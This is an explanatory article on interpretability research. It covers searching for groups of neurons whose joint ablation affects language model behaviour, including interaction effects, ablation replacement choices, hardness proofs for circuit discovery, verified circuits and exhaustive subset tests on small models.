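# Searching for groups of neurons that matter when removed together

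## What it means for a group of neurons to matter

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer transforms the list of numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes on a new list. Such a list is an activation vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of it, a single number that changes with the input. Training determines what each neuron does, but it is far from obvious which neurons the trained network relies on for, say, picking the right word after "an".

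One way to test whether neurons matter is to switch them off, which is called ablation, and see what gets worse. Neuroscientists do this too, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) notes that silencing a single cell in a living brain is technically hard. In an artificial network, the experimenter can overwrite any activation. The same review reports that when researchers ablated neurons one at a time in image classifiers, most made little difference to accuracy.

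A neuron whose removal has no effect may be useless for the task, or other neurons may do the same job and compensate for its loss. Removing neurons one at a time cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers remove several at once to look for groups that matter together. However, a network has far more groups than anyone can test.

### Neurons, ablation and the group effect

Studies take neurons from different activation vectors, so a claim that twelve neurons matter is hard to interpret without knowing which vector they belong to. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of the output of any network component. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, take neurons from the output vectors of whole layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron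 Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, takes them from the activations of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) inside a layer, the part that processes each position in the text separately.

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with another value and running the rest of the network with that value. Three common replacements are zero (zero ablation), the neuron's average over some set of inputs (mean ablation), and the neuron's value on a different input (resample ablation).

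The experimenter also needs an output measure *m*, which could be accuracy on a test, or the margin by which the network prefers the right answer to a wrong one. For a set of neurons S, the group effect is then

Δ(S) = *m*(nothing ablated) − *m*(all of S ablated).

Δ(S) is positive when removing S makes the network perform worse and negative when it makes the network perform better. Some researchers measure how far the output moves from the original instead of how good it is. This measure is zero before anything is removed, so Δ(S) is equal to that distance.

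### A network with six neurons

In a made-up network, the candidate pool (the neurons a search may choose from) has six members, A to F. The table shows the effect of ablating each neuron alone (on the diagonal) and each pair together.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| **B** | | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | | | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| **D** | | | | 0 | 2 | 0 |
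| **E** | | | | | 2 | 2 |
| **F** | | | | | | 0 |

For most groups in the table, the damage from removing the neurons together is the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Removing A does 4 damage and removing E does 2, so removing both does 6. There are two exceptions. Removing A and B together does only 4 damage instead of 7, and removing C and D together does 10, although removing either one alone does none. Larger groups add up in the same way apart from these two pairs, so removing all six neurons does 4 (A and B) + 2 (E) + 10 (C and D) = 16 damage.

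The interaction of a group is the difference between its effect and the sum of its members' single effects. For two neurons,

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j}).

For A and B this comes to 4 − 4 − 3 = −3. The value is negative because their contributions overlap, so ablating B after A does no further damage. For C and D it is +10. They are a backup pair: ablating either one alone has no effect because the other compensates, but ablating both does damage. F also scores zero alone, but because it is idle, so the single effects can't distinguish it from C or D.

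Real networks contain something close to C and D. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, for groups of neurons that recur across many texts. One group consists of six MLP neurons, each in a different layer, which push the model towards words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers measured damage by KL divergence, which is how far the model's probabilities for the next word have moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one of them removed. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised it to 0.65, removing the one in layer 12 as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. The researchers ran this test after ablating nearly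 all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, so the figures show how the six compensate for one another when little else is left. In the intact model, other neurons may also compensate. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing just one neuron was enough to raise the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

It is harder to say how common such interactions are. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) applies the subtraction above to 184 pairs among the thirty highest-ranked neurons of Llama-3.2-3B, and to 43 pairs among the top twenty of Qwen3-4B. The interactions varied from prompt to prompt like noise and did not add up to a consistent correction. But a ranking based on what each neuron does alone would put C and D at the bottom, so a sample from the top would never include them.

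### Three questions that sound alike

"Which neurons matter?" can mean several things, and the six-neuron network gives a different answer to each.

We could fix the group size, *k*, and look for the group of that size that does the most damage when removed. For *k* = 1, this is A. For *k* = 2, it is {C, D}, which does not contain A, and for *k* = 3, it is {A, C, D}, with an effect of 14.

Someone might instead fix the damage and ask for the smallest group that causes it. Suppose the network's answer changes once the effect reaches 4. Then A alone is enough, so {C, D} is not the smallest group, even though it does far more harm. But {C, D} is a minimal group, meaning that it has the required effect and none of its proper subsets does. {B, E}, with an effect of 5, is also minimal. A minimal group has no spare members, but the pool may still contain a smaller group with the required effect.

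One can also reverse the experiment by keeping a group and removing everything else in the pool. The aim is then to find the smallest group that preserves the answer, meaning that removing the rest causes damage below 4. A has to stay, because removing it alone causes damage of 4. C or D has to stay, because removing both causes damage of at least 10. If only A and C stay, removing B, D, E and F causes damage of 5, which is still too much, so B or E has to stay as well. The smallest sufficient group therefore has three members, and four groups qualify: A, with either C or D, and with either B or E. None of them contains both C and D, so a researcher who finds {A, B, C} and takes it for the full list of neurons involved will miss D.

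Whether neurons matter is usually described in terms of necessity and sufficiency. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the standard rule for single components: a component is necessary if removing it lowers performance, and sufficient if restoring it recovers performance. These terms need more care with groups. Removing {C, D} changes the answer, so the group is necessary, but neither C nor D is necessary on its own.

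Shilov and colleagues tested both properties. In the intact model, removing the six "an" neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept the six, plus four neurons that are active on almost any text, and removed the rest of the pool of 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. They also removed the whole pool except the four, because if that did no harm, any group would pass as sufficient. The median was 3.15, so the pool does matter. This is lower than the 4.99 from removing only the six, so a larger ablation can do less damage than a smaller one inside it.

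### What to put in a neuron's place

The size of Δ(S), which we have so far treated as given, depends on the replacement value, and a different value sometimes reverses the conclusion.

A neuron's activation can be usefully split into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes this split for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, but it also applies to neurons. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resampling keeps the average but replaces the deviation with one from another input. When resampling a group, the values can all come from the same other input or each from a different one. Using the same input keeps the neurons consistent with one another.

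Yavuz shows how much the choice of replacement value can matter. The experiment asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, to choose the right capital city from two options. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random ones did almost nothing. But the margin barely moved when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, or their mean values. These neurons hardly vary from question to question, with a typical activation of 2.53 in size and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model needs them at roughly their usual level, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they carry information about particular capitals such as Paris or Stockholm.

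*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. The evidence on how much the choice of replacement value matters is mixed. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation across seven language models on grammar tests. The performance drops from the two methods correlate at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, at 0.766 in Gemma and at only 0.541 in GPT-2. The five high correlations are weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because this version of mean ablation sets every neuron to the same overall average. In those five models that average is almost zero, so the two methods were nearly the same.

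*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three ways of replacing neuron activations in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating the neurons linked to language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points when the replacement values came from contrasting inputs, and by 6.2 points when they were means. The size of the effect depended on the method, but under all three, the neurons linked to a domain mattered more to that domain than to others. The choice of replacement can also change measured interactions. In *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), a three-way interaction among groups of attention heads was 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

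Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the figures differ. Overwriting an activation can hurt a network in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the input, which is the loss the experimenter wants to measure. It can also feed the later layers a false signal, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The later layers then behave as if the input were different, or they receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

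Optimal ablation addresses spoofing by replacing the activation with the constant c* that minimizes g(c), the expected loss when the constant c replaces the activation. If a method chooses its replacement independently of the input, whether that is zero, the mean or a random draw, its expected loss is the average of g over the values it might choose. That average cannot be lower than the minimum, g(c*), so no such method can give a smaller effect than the optimal constant. The optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do, so any extra damage they cause must come from spoofing.

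Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large in GPT-2 small, which they tested on sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. The components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the percentages may not apply to single neurons.

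A practical drawback of optimal ablation for group searches is that the best constants depend on which other components are removed, so each candidate group needs its own round of training. Li and Janson consider this intractable for a search that tests candidates one after another. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can also miss a constant signal that the network needs, so Yavuz's twelve neurons would presumably score close to zero. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Zero ablation tests whether the network can do without a neuron altogether, while resampling from similar inputs tests whether it needs the information the neuron carries about a particular input. A zero-ablation result therefore doesn't show whether the network needs that input-specific information.

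A misleading Δ(S) for a given group is a measurement error, and it can come from the replacement values, the output measure or the inputs. *Mechanistic Tomography* observes that a mechanism can improve a model's probabilities over text in general but work against the right answer on one narrow task. Removing it then looks like an improvement if only that task is tested. On some texts ending in "an", including stock phrases such as "to give you an", removing the six neurons identified by Shilov and colleagues changed almost nothing. An experimenter who had tested only those texts would have dismissed the group.

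### Too many groups to test

If the measurement is sound, the most damaging group of a given size is easy to define. It is also easy to find in principle, by ablating every group of that size and keeping the one whose removal does the most damage.

BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, shows why this fails. Dalvi and colleagues count 9,984 neurons in it, 768 in each of 13 layers, including the embedding layer. That gives 9,984 × 9,983 / 2 = 49,835,136 pairs, about 1.66 × 10¹¹ triples and about 2.7 × 10³³ groups of ten. At 1,000 ablations a second, testing every pair would take 14 hours and every triple about five years. Testing every group of ten would take more than 10²² years, which faster hardware could not make feasible. These times assume that each group is tested on only one input. With a hundred inputs, still a modest number, the pairs alone would take about two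 months.

BERT-base is small by present standards. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all, and testing every pair of them would take more than three years at the same speed.

Researchers therefore use shortcuts. Sajjad and colleagues write in their survey that finding groups of neurons by ablation means trying all possible combinations, which is an NP-hard problem (one for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case), and they list four alternatives. Leave-one-out scoring ablates each neuron alone and relies on the resulting scores. Beam search builds a group one neuron at a time, keeping several promising partial groups. A differentiable model gives each neuron a number between "keep" and "remove", which is adjusted by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. Correlation clustering groups neurons with similar activations,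 so that researchers can ablate whole clusters. All four are approximations, they warn, and "may incur search errors". In most of the works they cite for these methods, researchers removed pixels or words rather than neurons, or did not ablate anything. Another approach, not on their list, tests large groups first and splits those whose removal does damage.

Search error is the difference between the effect of the best group of the allowed size and the effect of the group that the search returned. In the six-neuron network, the best pair has an effect of 10. A search that returns {A, E}, which has an effect of 6, has a search error of 4. If it returned {A, B}, the search error would be 6. The reported effect may be accurate in both cases, but it would be a mistake to assume that no other pair has a larger effect.

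A better search does not reduce measurement error and can even make the problem worse, because every search is guided by Δ(S). If zero ablation exaggerates the importance of neurons with a large constant signal, a search with zero search error under zero ablation will find those neurons. Yavuz chose the twelve neurons in the capitals experiment by their zero-ablation effect, and this selection produced a group of neurons with a large constant signal.

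Measurement error is also easier to catch than search error. A researcher can check for measurement error by ablating the same group again with another replacement value, another output measure or other inputs, as Yavuz did. Search error can't be detected from the returned group alone, because computing it requires knowing the effect of the best group. For groups of ten in BERT-base, there are too many candidates to find that effect by testing them all.

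## Why no fast method can be guaranteed to find the best group

The large number of groups in a network like BERT-base does not by itself make the search hard. If neurons never interacted, a group's effect would be the sum of its members' individual effects, and the most damaging group of ten would be the ten neurons with the largest individual effects. Finding them would take 9,984 ablations and a sort, or about ten seconds at 1,000 ablations a second.

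Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, warn against judging a problem's difficulty by its number of candidate solutions. Their example is the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between the houses in a town. The number of possible cable plans grows exponentially with the number of houses, yet fast methods find the cheapest plan by exploiting the problem's structure.

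When neurons interact, sorting them by their single effects no longer reliably finds the best group. In the six-neuron network, sorting returns {A, B}, which does 4 damage, while {C, D} does 10. This example shows that sorting can fail, but ruling out every fast method requires a proof.

### What the survey's source proves

Sajjad and colleagues write that finding groups of neurons by ablation is NP-hard, citing a 2007 paper by Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, *Computing Optimal Subsets*. That paper is about choosing the set of items that best fits someone's stated preferences, not about neurons. Its main example is a president who picks three senators for a committee. He wants at least two members who are Republican or conservative. If he gets them, he also wants at least two experienced members, so that the committee's advice carries weight; otherwise he prefers inexperienced members,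 who are easier to influence.

The value of an experienced senator therefore depends on who else is on the committee, much as the effect of removing D depends on whether C is still there. Binshtok and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard when the preferences take the form of a TCP-net, a list of conditional preferences together with statements about which properties matter more. The survey's claim about neurons is right, but the source it cites doesn't establish it, because someone would still have to show that the effects of ablation in a neural network can be as complicated as those preferences.

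### A hardness result for neurons

Adolfi and colleagues give the missing proof for multilayer perceptrons. In their networks, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's final output is always 0 or 1.

In the Bounded Local Circuit Ablation problem, we are given a multilayer perceptron, an input and a number *u*. The task is to find a set of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the network's output on that input, or report that no such set exists. "Bounded" refers to the limit *u*, and "local" to the single input. Removing a neuron here means zero ablation.

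Finding a group of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the network's answer is no harder than finding the most damaging group of that size. Let the output measure be 1 if the network gives its original answer and 0 if it doesn't. Then Δ(S) is 1 for every group S whose removal changes the answer and 0 for every other group. A method that always found the most damaging group of at most *u* neurons would therefore find a group that changes the answer whenever one exists.

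Adolfi and colleagues prove that the ablation problem is NP-complete. A proposed group is easy to check by removing it and running the network once, but finding such a group is as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If a method solved the ablation problem in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grew no faster than some fixed power of the network's size, then every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false, although nobody has proved this.

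### Turning a party into a network

The proof starts from CLIQUE, another problem known to be NP-hard. In everyday terms, CLIQUE asks whether a party includes *k* guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn any guest list into a network in which removing *k* neurons can change the answer exactly when such a group of guests exists. A fast method for the ablation problem would therefore also solve CLIQUE quickly.

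Each guest gets three neurons: a driver, a brake and a switch. An input neuron keeps every driver and brake at 1. The driver adds 1 to the switch's total and the brake subtracts 2, so the total is −1 and the switch outputs 0. Each pair of guests who know each other also gets a pair neuron, which outputs 1 only if both guests' switches are on. The network outputs 1 when at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2, the number of pairs among *k* people, of the pair neurons are on.

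In the intact network every switch is off, so the output is 0. Removing a guest's brake turns on that guest's switch, and no other removal turns on a switch. Removing *k* neurons therefore changes the output only if they are the brakes of *k* guests who all know one another.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cem all know one another, that Dia knows only Cem, and that *k* is 3. The network has 18 neurons. Removing the brakes of Ann, Ben and Cem turns on three pair neurons, which is enough to change the output. Removing the brakes of Ann, Cem and Dia turns on only two. Removing any one or two neurons does not change the output, so testing single neurons and pairs does not help in choosing which three to remove.

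A finer output measure would give more information, but the search would still be hard. Suppose a researcher counts how many pair neurons are on. The brakes of any two guests who know each other then form a backup pair, and removing both raises the count by one. The effect of removing a larger group of brakes is the sum of these pairwise interactions, so the researcher could measure every pair and then predict the effect of any group exactly. Finding the best group of *k* would still be NP-hard, because the researcher could tell from its effect whether the party has a clique of that size.

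### Small groups, shallow networks and rough answers

Researchers usually want small groups, so a method would be useful even if the number of ablations it needed grew steeply with the size of the group, as long as it grew slowly with the size of the network. If a method needed 2ᵏ × *n* ablations to find a group of *k* neurons among *n*, finding a group of ten in BERT-base would take about ten million ablations, or less than three hours at 1,000 a second. Testing every group takes far more ablations because *k* appears in the exponent of *n*, so each additional neuron in the group multiplies the number of ablations by a factor that depends on the size of the network.

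Adolfi and colleagues show that the ablation problem is W[1]-hard when *k* is kept small. This means that, unless a second widely held conjecture is false, no method can guarantee a running time of 2ᵏ × *n*, or of any other function of *k* times a fixed power of *n*. Limiting the network's depth doesn't help either, because the party network has five layers, one input and one output, however many guests there are.

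Adolfi and colleagues also show, under the same conjecture, that no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a group that changes the output and is at most a fixed number of times as large as the smallest such group, whether that number is two or a hundred. Under similar assumptions, they rule out fast methods that are right with high probability or that fail on only a few networks.

These approximation results are about the size of the group, whereas search error is about its effect. A similar conclusion about the effect follows from NP-hardness when the measure is 1 if removing the group changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Because no effect lies between 0 and 1, a fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the largest possible effect would have to return a group that changes the answer whenever one exists. This argument does not apply to graded measures such as accuracy or KL divergence.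 Adolfi and colleagues suggest approximating the output for future work.

Finding the inputs that matter is similarly hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) looked for small sets of input variables that settle a classifier's decision, meaning that the decision would probably stay the same if all the other variables were random. There are many sets to consider, and checking even one exactly requires computing a probability over a vast number of inputs. Random sampling largely solves the checking problem, but the search remains hard. Returning all *d* variables gives a set at most *d* times larger than the smallest one that works. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor of *d* raised to any fixed power below 1, unless P = NP.

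### When greedy search has a guarantee

Some problems with interactions do allow a useful guarantee. A greedy search, which adds the neuron with the largest gain at each step, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible effect if Δ meets two conditions:

- Δ is monotone: adding a neuron to a group never lowers the group's effect.
- Δ is submodular: a neuron never adds more to a large group than to a smaller group inside it. For S ⊆ T and a neuron *i* outside T, this means Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S) ≥ Δ(T ∪ {i}) − Δ(T).

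To prove this, let OPT be the effect of the best group of *k* neurons, and let S be the group the search has built so far. Because Δ is monotone, adding the whole best group to S would raise the effect to at least OPT. Because Δ is submodular, the gains from adding each of those neurons to S on its own must sum to at least the remaining gap, OPT − Δ(S), so at least one neuron closes at least 1/*k* of the gap. The greedy search picks the neuron with the largest gain, so each step closes at least that fraction. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ × OPT, which is less than OPT/e, or about 37% of OPT.

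Overlapping neurons such as A and B satisfy the submodular condition, because B adds 3 to an empty group but nothing to a group that already contains A. C and D violate it, because D adds nothing to an empty group but adds 10 to {C}. A greedy search for two neurons would take A and then E, for an effect of 6. This is 60% of the best pair's effect, which is below the guarantee. If removing C and D together had an effect of 1,000 instead of 10, the search would still return {A, E}, with 0.6% of the best effect.

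Real networks can also violate the monotone condition. In one case reported by Shilov and colleagues, a larger ablation did less damage than a smaller one contained within it. The 63% guarantee therefore may not hold for a neural network, and a researcher who has measured only the effects of removing neurons one at a time can't tell whether it does.

### Ways around the hardness results

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every fast method fails on some networks, but those networks may be nothing like trained ones. The party network, for example, was not trained. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce structure that makes the search easier. For instance, if a network has many groups that do the same job, a search is more likely to find one of them, although the researcher then has several competing explanations for the same behaviour.

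They think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks are not easy cases. Much of it comes from experiments in which fast methods returned inconsistent results, or groups that did not reproduce the network's behaviour. These experiments show that current methods make mistakes on trained networks, but a better fast method might still succeed, and some of the mistakes may be measurement errors.

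A more dependable option is to shrink the candidate pool. Adolfi and colleagues also study a robustness problem, which asks whether a network's answer survives the removal of every group of up to *k* neurons from a chosen pool. Testing every group settles this, and the running time grows steeply only with the size of the pool. A pool of 20 neurons has 1,048,576 subsets, which would take about 17 minutes to test on one input at 1,000 ablations a second. A pool of 30 would take 12 days, and a pool of 40 about 35 years.

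Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of three of their groups, with seven to nine neurons each, after removing most of the other neurons in the pool. A group of nine has 512 subsets, and they measured the average damage from removing each one over 100 prompts. This test will detect any backup pair inside the pool. But if C is in the pool and its backup D isn't, removing C will appear harmless.

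Another option is to search for a group that meets a weaker condition. Adolfi and colleagues call a sufficient group (one that preserves the answer on its own) quasi-minimal if it has at least one known "breaking point", a neuron whose removal makes the group insufficient. The other members may be superfluous.

The search for such a group puts the neurons in some order and keeps more and more of them. Keeping none fails and keeping all works, so at some point adding one neuron makes the difference. To find that point, the search tests halfway, discards the half it no longer needs and repeats. For the 9,984 neurons of BERT-base, 14 tests would be enough.

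The result depends heavily on the order. If the search adds the six neurons in order from F to A, and damage of 4 changes the answer, it keeps all six, including the idle F, and identifies only A as a breaking point. Adolfi and colleagues prove their results for sufficient groups and for a related problem in which activations from one input replace those from another. The halving trick would also work for ablation if removing the whole pool changes the answer, but the group it found could be far larger than necessary.

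The last option is to guarantee correctness but not speed. Because the ablation problem for a single input is NP-complete, one can translate it efficiently into SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. SAT solvers can take exponentially long in the worst case, but they are often fast in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this approach but do not test it. They also show that finding a sufficient group that works on every possible input belongs to a harder class of problems, for which no such efficient translation is expected.

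### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, also accept long running times in exchange for guarantees. They search for circuits, the parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is fixed or replaced. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, but Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. They join the network to a copy of the circuit and use the verifier to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance in that region.

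A circuit can be certified as robust in two ways. An input-robust circuit stays close to the full network for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. A patching-robust circuit stays close when the removed parts are given any values that some input in that region could produce. Patching robustness guards against measurement error from the choice of replacement value.

They also want circuits with no unnecessary components. Their basic algorithm goes through the components one by one and removes each one that the circuit can do without. This can leave unnecessary components in place when two of them cancel each other out. In one of their examples, a network computes *v*₁ − *v*₂ + *v*₃, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are always equal. Removing either *v*₁ or *v*₂ alone changes the output, so the algorithm keeps both, although removing them together would change nothing. This is the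 reverse of a backup pair, where the output changes only if both components are removed.

Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, the algorithm finds a circuit that contains no smaller working circuit, although a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network. Certifying both kinds of robustness together can ensure that this condition holds, but the proof assumes that any mixture of activations from different inputs could also arise from a single input. This is a strong assumption because neurons in a network depend on one another.

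Hadad and colleagues search for the smallest circuit using groups whose removal does damage, which they call blocking sets. Under the same condition, the smallest circuit is the smallest set that contains at least one member of every blocking set. In the six-neuron network, if damage of 4 changes the answer, the minimal blocking sets are {A}, {C, D} and {B, E}, and each of the four smallest sufficient groups contains one neuron from each set. Listing all the blocking sets is infeasible in a large network, so they listed only those with up to three members. This gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and in some runs the basic algorithm's circuit matched the bound, which proves that no smaller one exists.

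They tested the method on small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. For one that recognizes handwritten digits, the components were single neurons. The input-robust circuits had about 16 neurons on average and took about ten minutes each to find. Sampling found circuits of about 13 neurons in less than a second, but only 19.2% of them were robust over the whole region. For the other three classifiers, the components were convolutional filters, which are sets of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The search was slowest for a classifier of everyday objects, where each patching-robust circuit had about 66 filters and took 90 minutes to find.

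None of these guarantees establishes that a group does more damage when removed than any other group of the same size. They also can't currently be obtained for the language models in which researchers look for groups of neurons. Hadad and colleagues write that verifiers can now handle networks with millions of parameters, but that transformers, the type of network to which BERT-base and Llama-3.1-8B belong, remain a major challenge.

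## Testing every subset: 4,096 combinations of twelve neurons

A pool of twelve neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, so a researcher can test them all. Yavuz did this with more than thirty pools in four small language models. Within each pool, the search cannot miss the best group of any size, because it tests every group. The work is a preprint by a single engineer, who describes the results as pilot-scale.

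### Eighteen neurons and a riddle

The idea came from a demonstration by Goodfire, an American company that studies how neural networks work inside. In an essay published in October 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the neurons of modern language models are much easier to interpret than most researchers in the field believe. As IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he relies partly on a preliminary audit of Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B, which suggested that most neurons have one main function.

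The Goodfire essay also includes an experiment on a group of neurons. Asked a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar", the villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons it had linked to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero. According to Yavuz, the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

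The comparison with random neurons shows that this group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary, whether a different group would have the same effect, or whether the neurons' effects add up. Yavuz also points out that the public write-up does not explain how Goodfire chose the size of the group or what it put in the neurons' place. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues more broadly in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that a neuron with a clear role of its own could contribute to something quite different when it is active with another.

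Eighteen neurons have 262,144 subsets. At 1,000 ablations a second, testing them all on one input would take less than five minutes. But Qwen3-32B was too large for Yavuz's hardware, so the experiments use other neurons, in models at most about a twentieth of its size. They therefore can't confirm or refute anything about Goodfire's 18 neurons.

### Choosing the twelve and filling in the table

Yavuz changes the MLP neurons only at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The output measure is the margin between the right answer and a particular wrong one:

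*m* = logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer).

A logit is the score a model gives each possible next word before turning the scores into probabilities. Yavuz divides each group effect by *m*₀, the margin with nothing ablated. A result of 0.27 means the model lost 27% of its margin, and a result above 1 means the wrong answer is now ahead, which Yavuz calls a flip.

Whether neurons seem to interact can depend on this choice of measure. Suppose that "Scar" and "Simba" are the only possible answers, that "Scar" leads by a margin of 6 logits, and that removing either of two neurons lowers the margin by 3. Removing both lowers it by 6, so the interaction in the margin is zero. In probabilities, the same neurons look almost like a backup pair. Removing one lowers the probability of "Scar" from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045, while removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of 0.498.

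To choose a pool, Yavuz first ranks neurons by a gradient estimate of their individual effects, which takes much less computation than ablating each one. Yavuz then ablates neurons one at a time, covering all those in two layers in the first study and the 300 with the highest estimates in the second. The pool consists of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate. Yavuz includes the second six so that neurons with a weak measured effect can also enter the pool.

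The table of all subsets then answers several questions, which the six-neuron network from earlier can illustrate. It has 64 subsets.

- **Do the effects add up?** For every subset, Yavuz compares the measured effect with the sum of its members' single effects. R² is the share of the variation in the measured effects that these sums account for, and the slope is how much the measured effect rises when the sum rises by one. Both are 1 if neurons never interact. In the six-neuron network, even the best-fitting straight line accounts for only 13% of the variation, mainly because the sums miss the joint effect of C and D.
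- **Which pairs interact?** Twelve neurons form 66 pairs. Yavuz counts an interaction if it exceeds both 5% of the full group's effect and three times the measurement noise.
- **Which groups are minimal?** With a threshold of 4, the six-neuron network has three minimal groups, {A}, {B, E} and {C, D}.
- **Are there disjoint alternatives?** These are two minimal groups with no neuron in common. Any two of the three groups just listed qualify.

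An early version of Yavuz's test for minimal groups checked only the subsets formed by leaving out one member. This can give the wrong result when removing a smaller group does more damage than removing a larger one that contains it. In a group of three, for example, one neuron might reach the threshold when removed alone, even though no pair does. The complete table let Yavuz look up every proper subset and correct the test.

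### Capital cities

In the first study, the capitals experiment, zeroing twelve neurons cut Qwen3-0.6B's margin by 27% on ten two-option questions. Yavuz had planned to count a subset as effective if zeroing it removed half of the margin, but none of the 4,096 subsets did so in the pilot run, so the threshold became half of the full group's effect.

Within the pool of twelve, the neurons' effects were close to additive (R² = 0.99, slope = 1.00), and no pair interacted strongly enough to count. Each question had between 15 and 306 minimal groups, and for eight of the ten questions, some of these groups had no neurons in common. The same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the order of the options.

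The results also carried over to other prompts. Rewording a question left the ranking of the subsets almost unchanged, and removing the same twelve neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new capital questions. These neurons' activations hardly vary from one capital question to the next, so the results don't show that the group stores knowledge of capitals.

Testing every subset does not help with this problem, because all 4,096 measurements use zero ablation and could share the same measurement error. Comparing the group with random neurons does not help either, although the group passed that test.

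### From Scar to Simba

For the second study, Yavuz wrote twenty questions that take two steps to answer, like the riddle in Goodfire's demonstration. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step leads to Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and the second leads to Scar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already identified small sets of neurons that encode such intermediate steps. Yavuz asks how much of such a set is necessary.

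The three models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They got nearly all the individual facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the twenty combined questions correctly. A typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept a question only if a model answered it correctly with a margin of at least 1 and also got both steps right separately.

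Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take when the input is only the first step, here the question of who the main character of *The Lion King* is, rather than zeroing them. This is called patching, a form of resample ablation in which the experimenter deliberately chooses the other input. Yavuz selected a separate pool of twelve neurons for each question, based on how much patching lowered the margin.

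| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where patching all twelve flips the answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, range | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| R² | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
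| Pairs that interact | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

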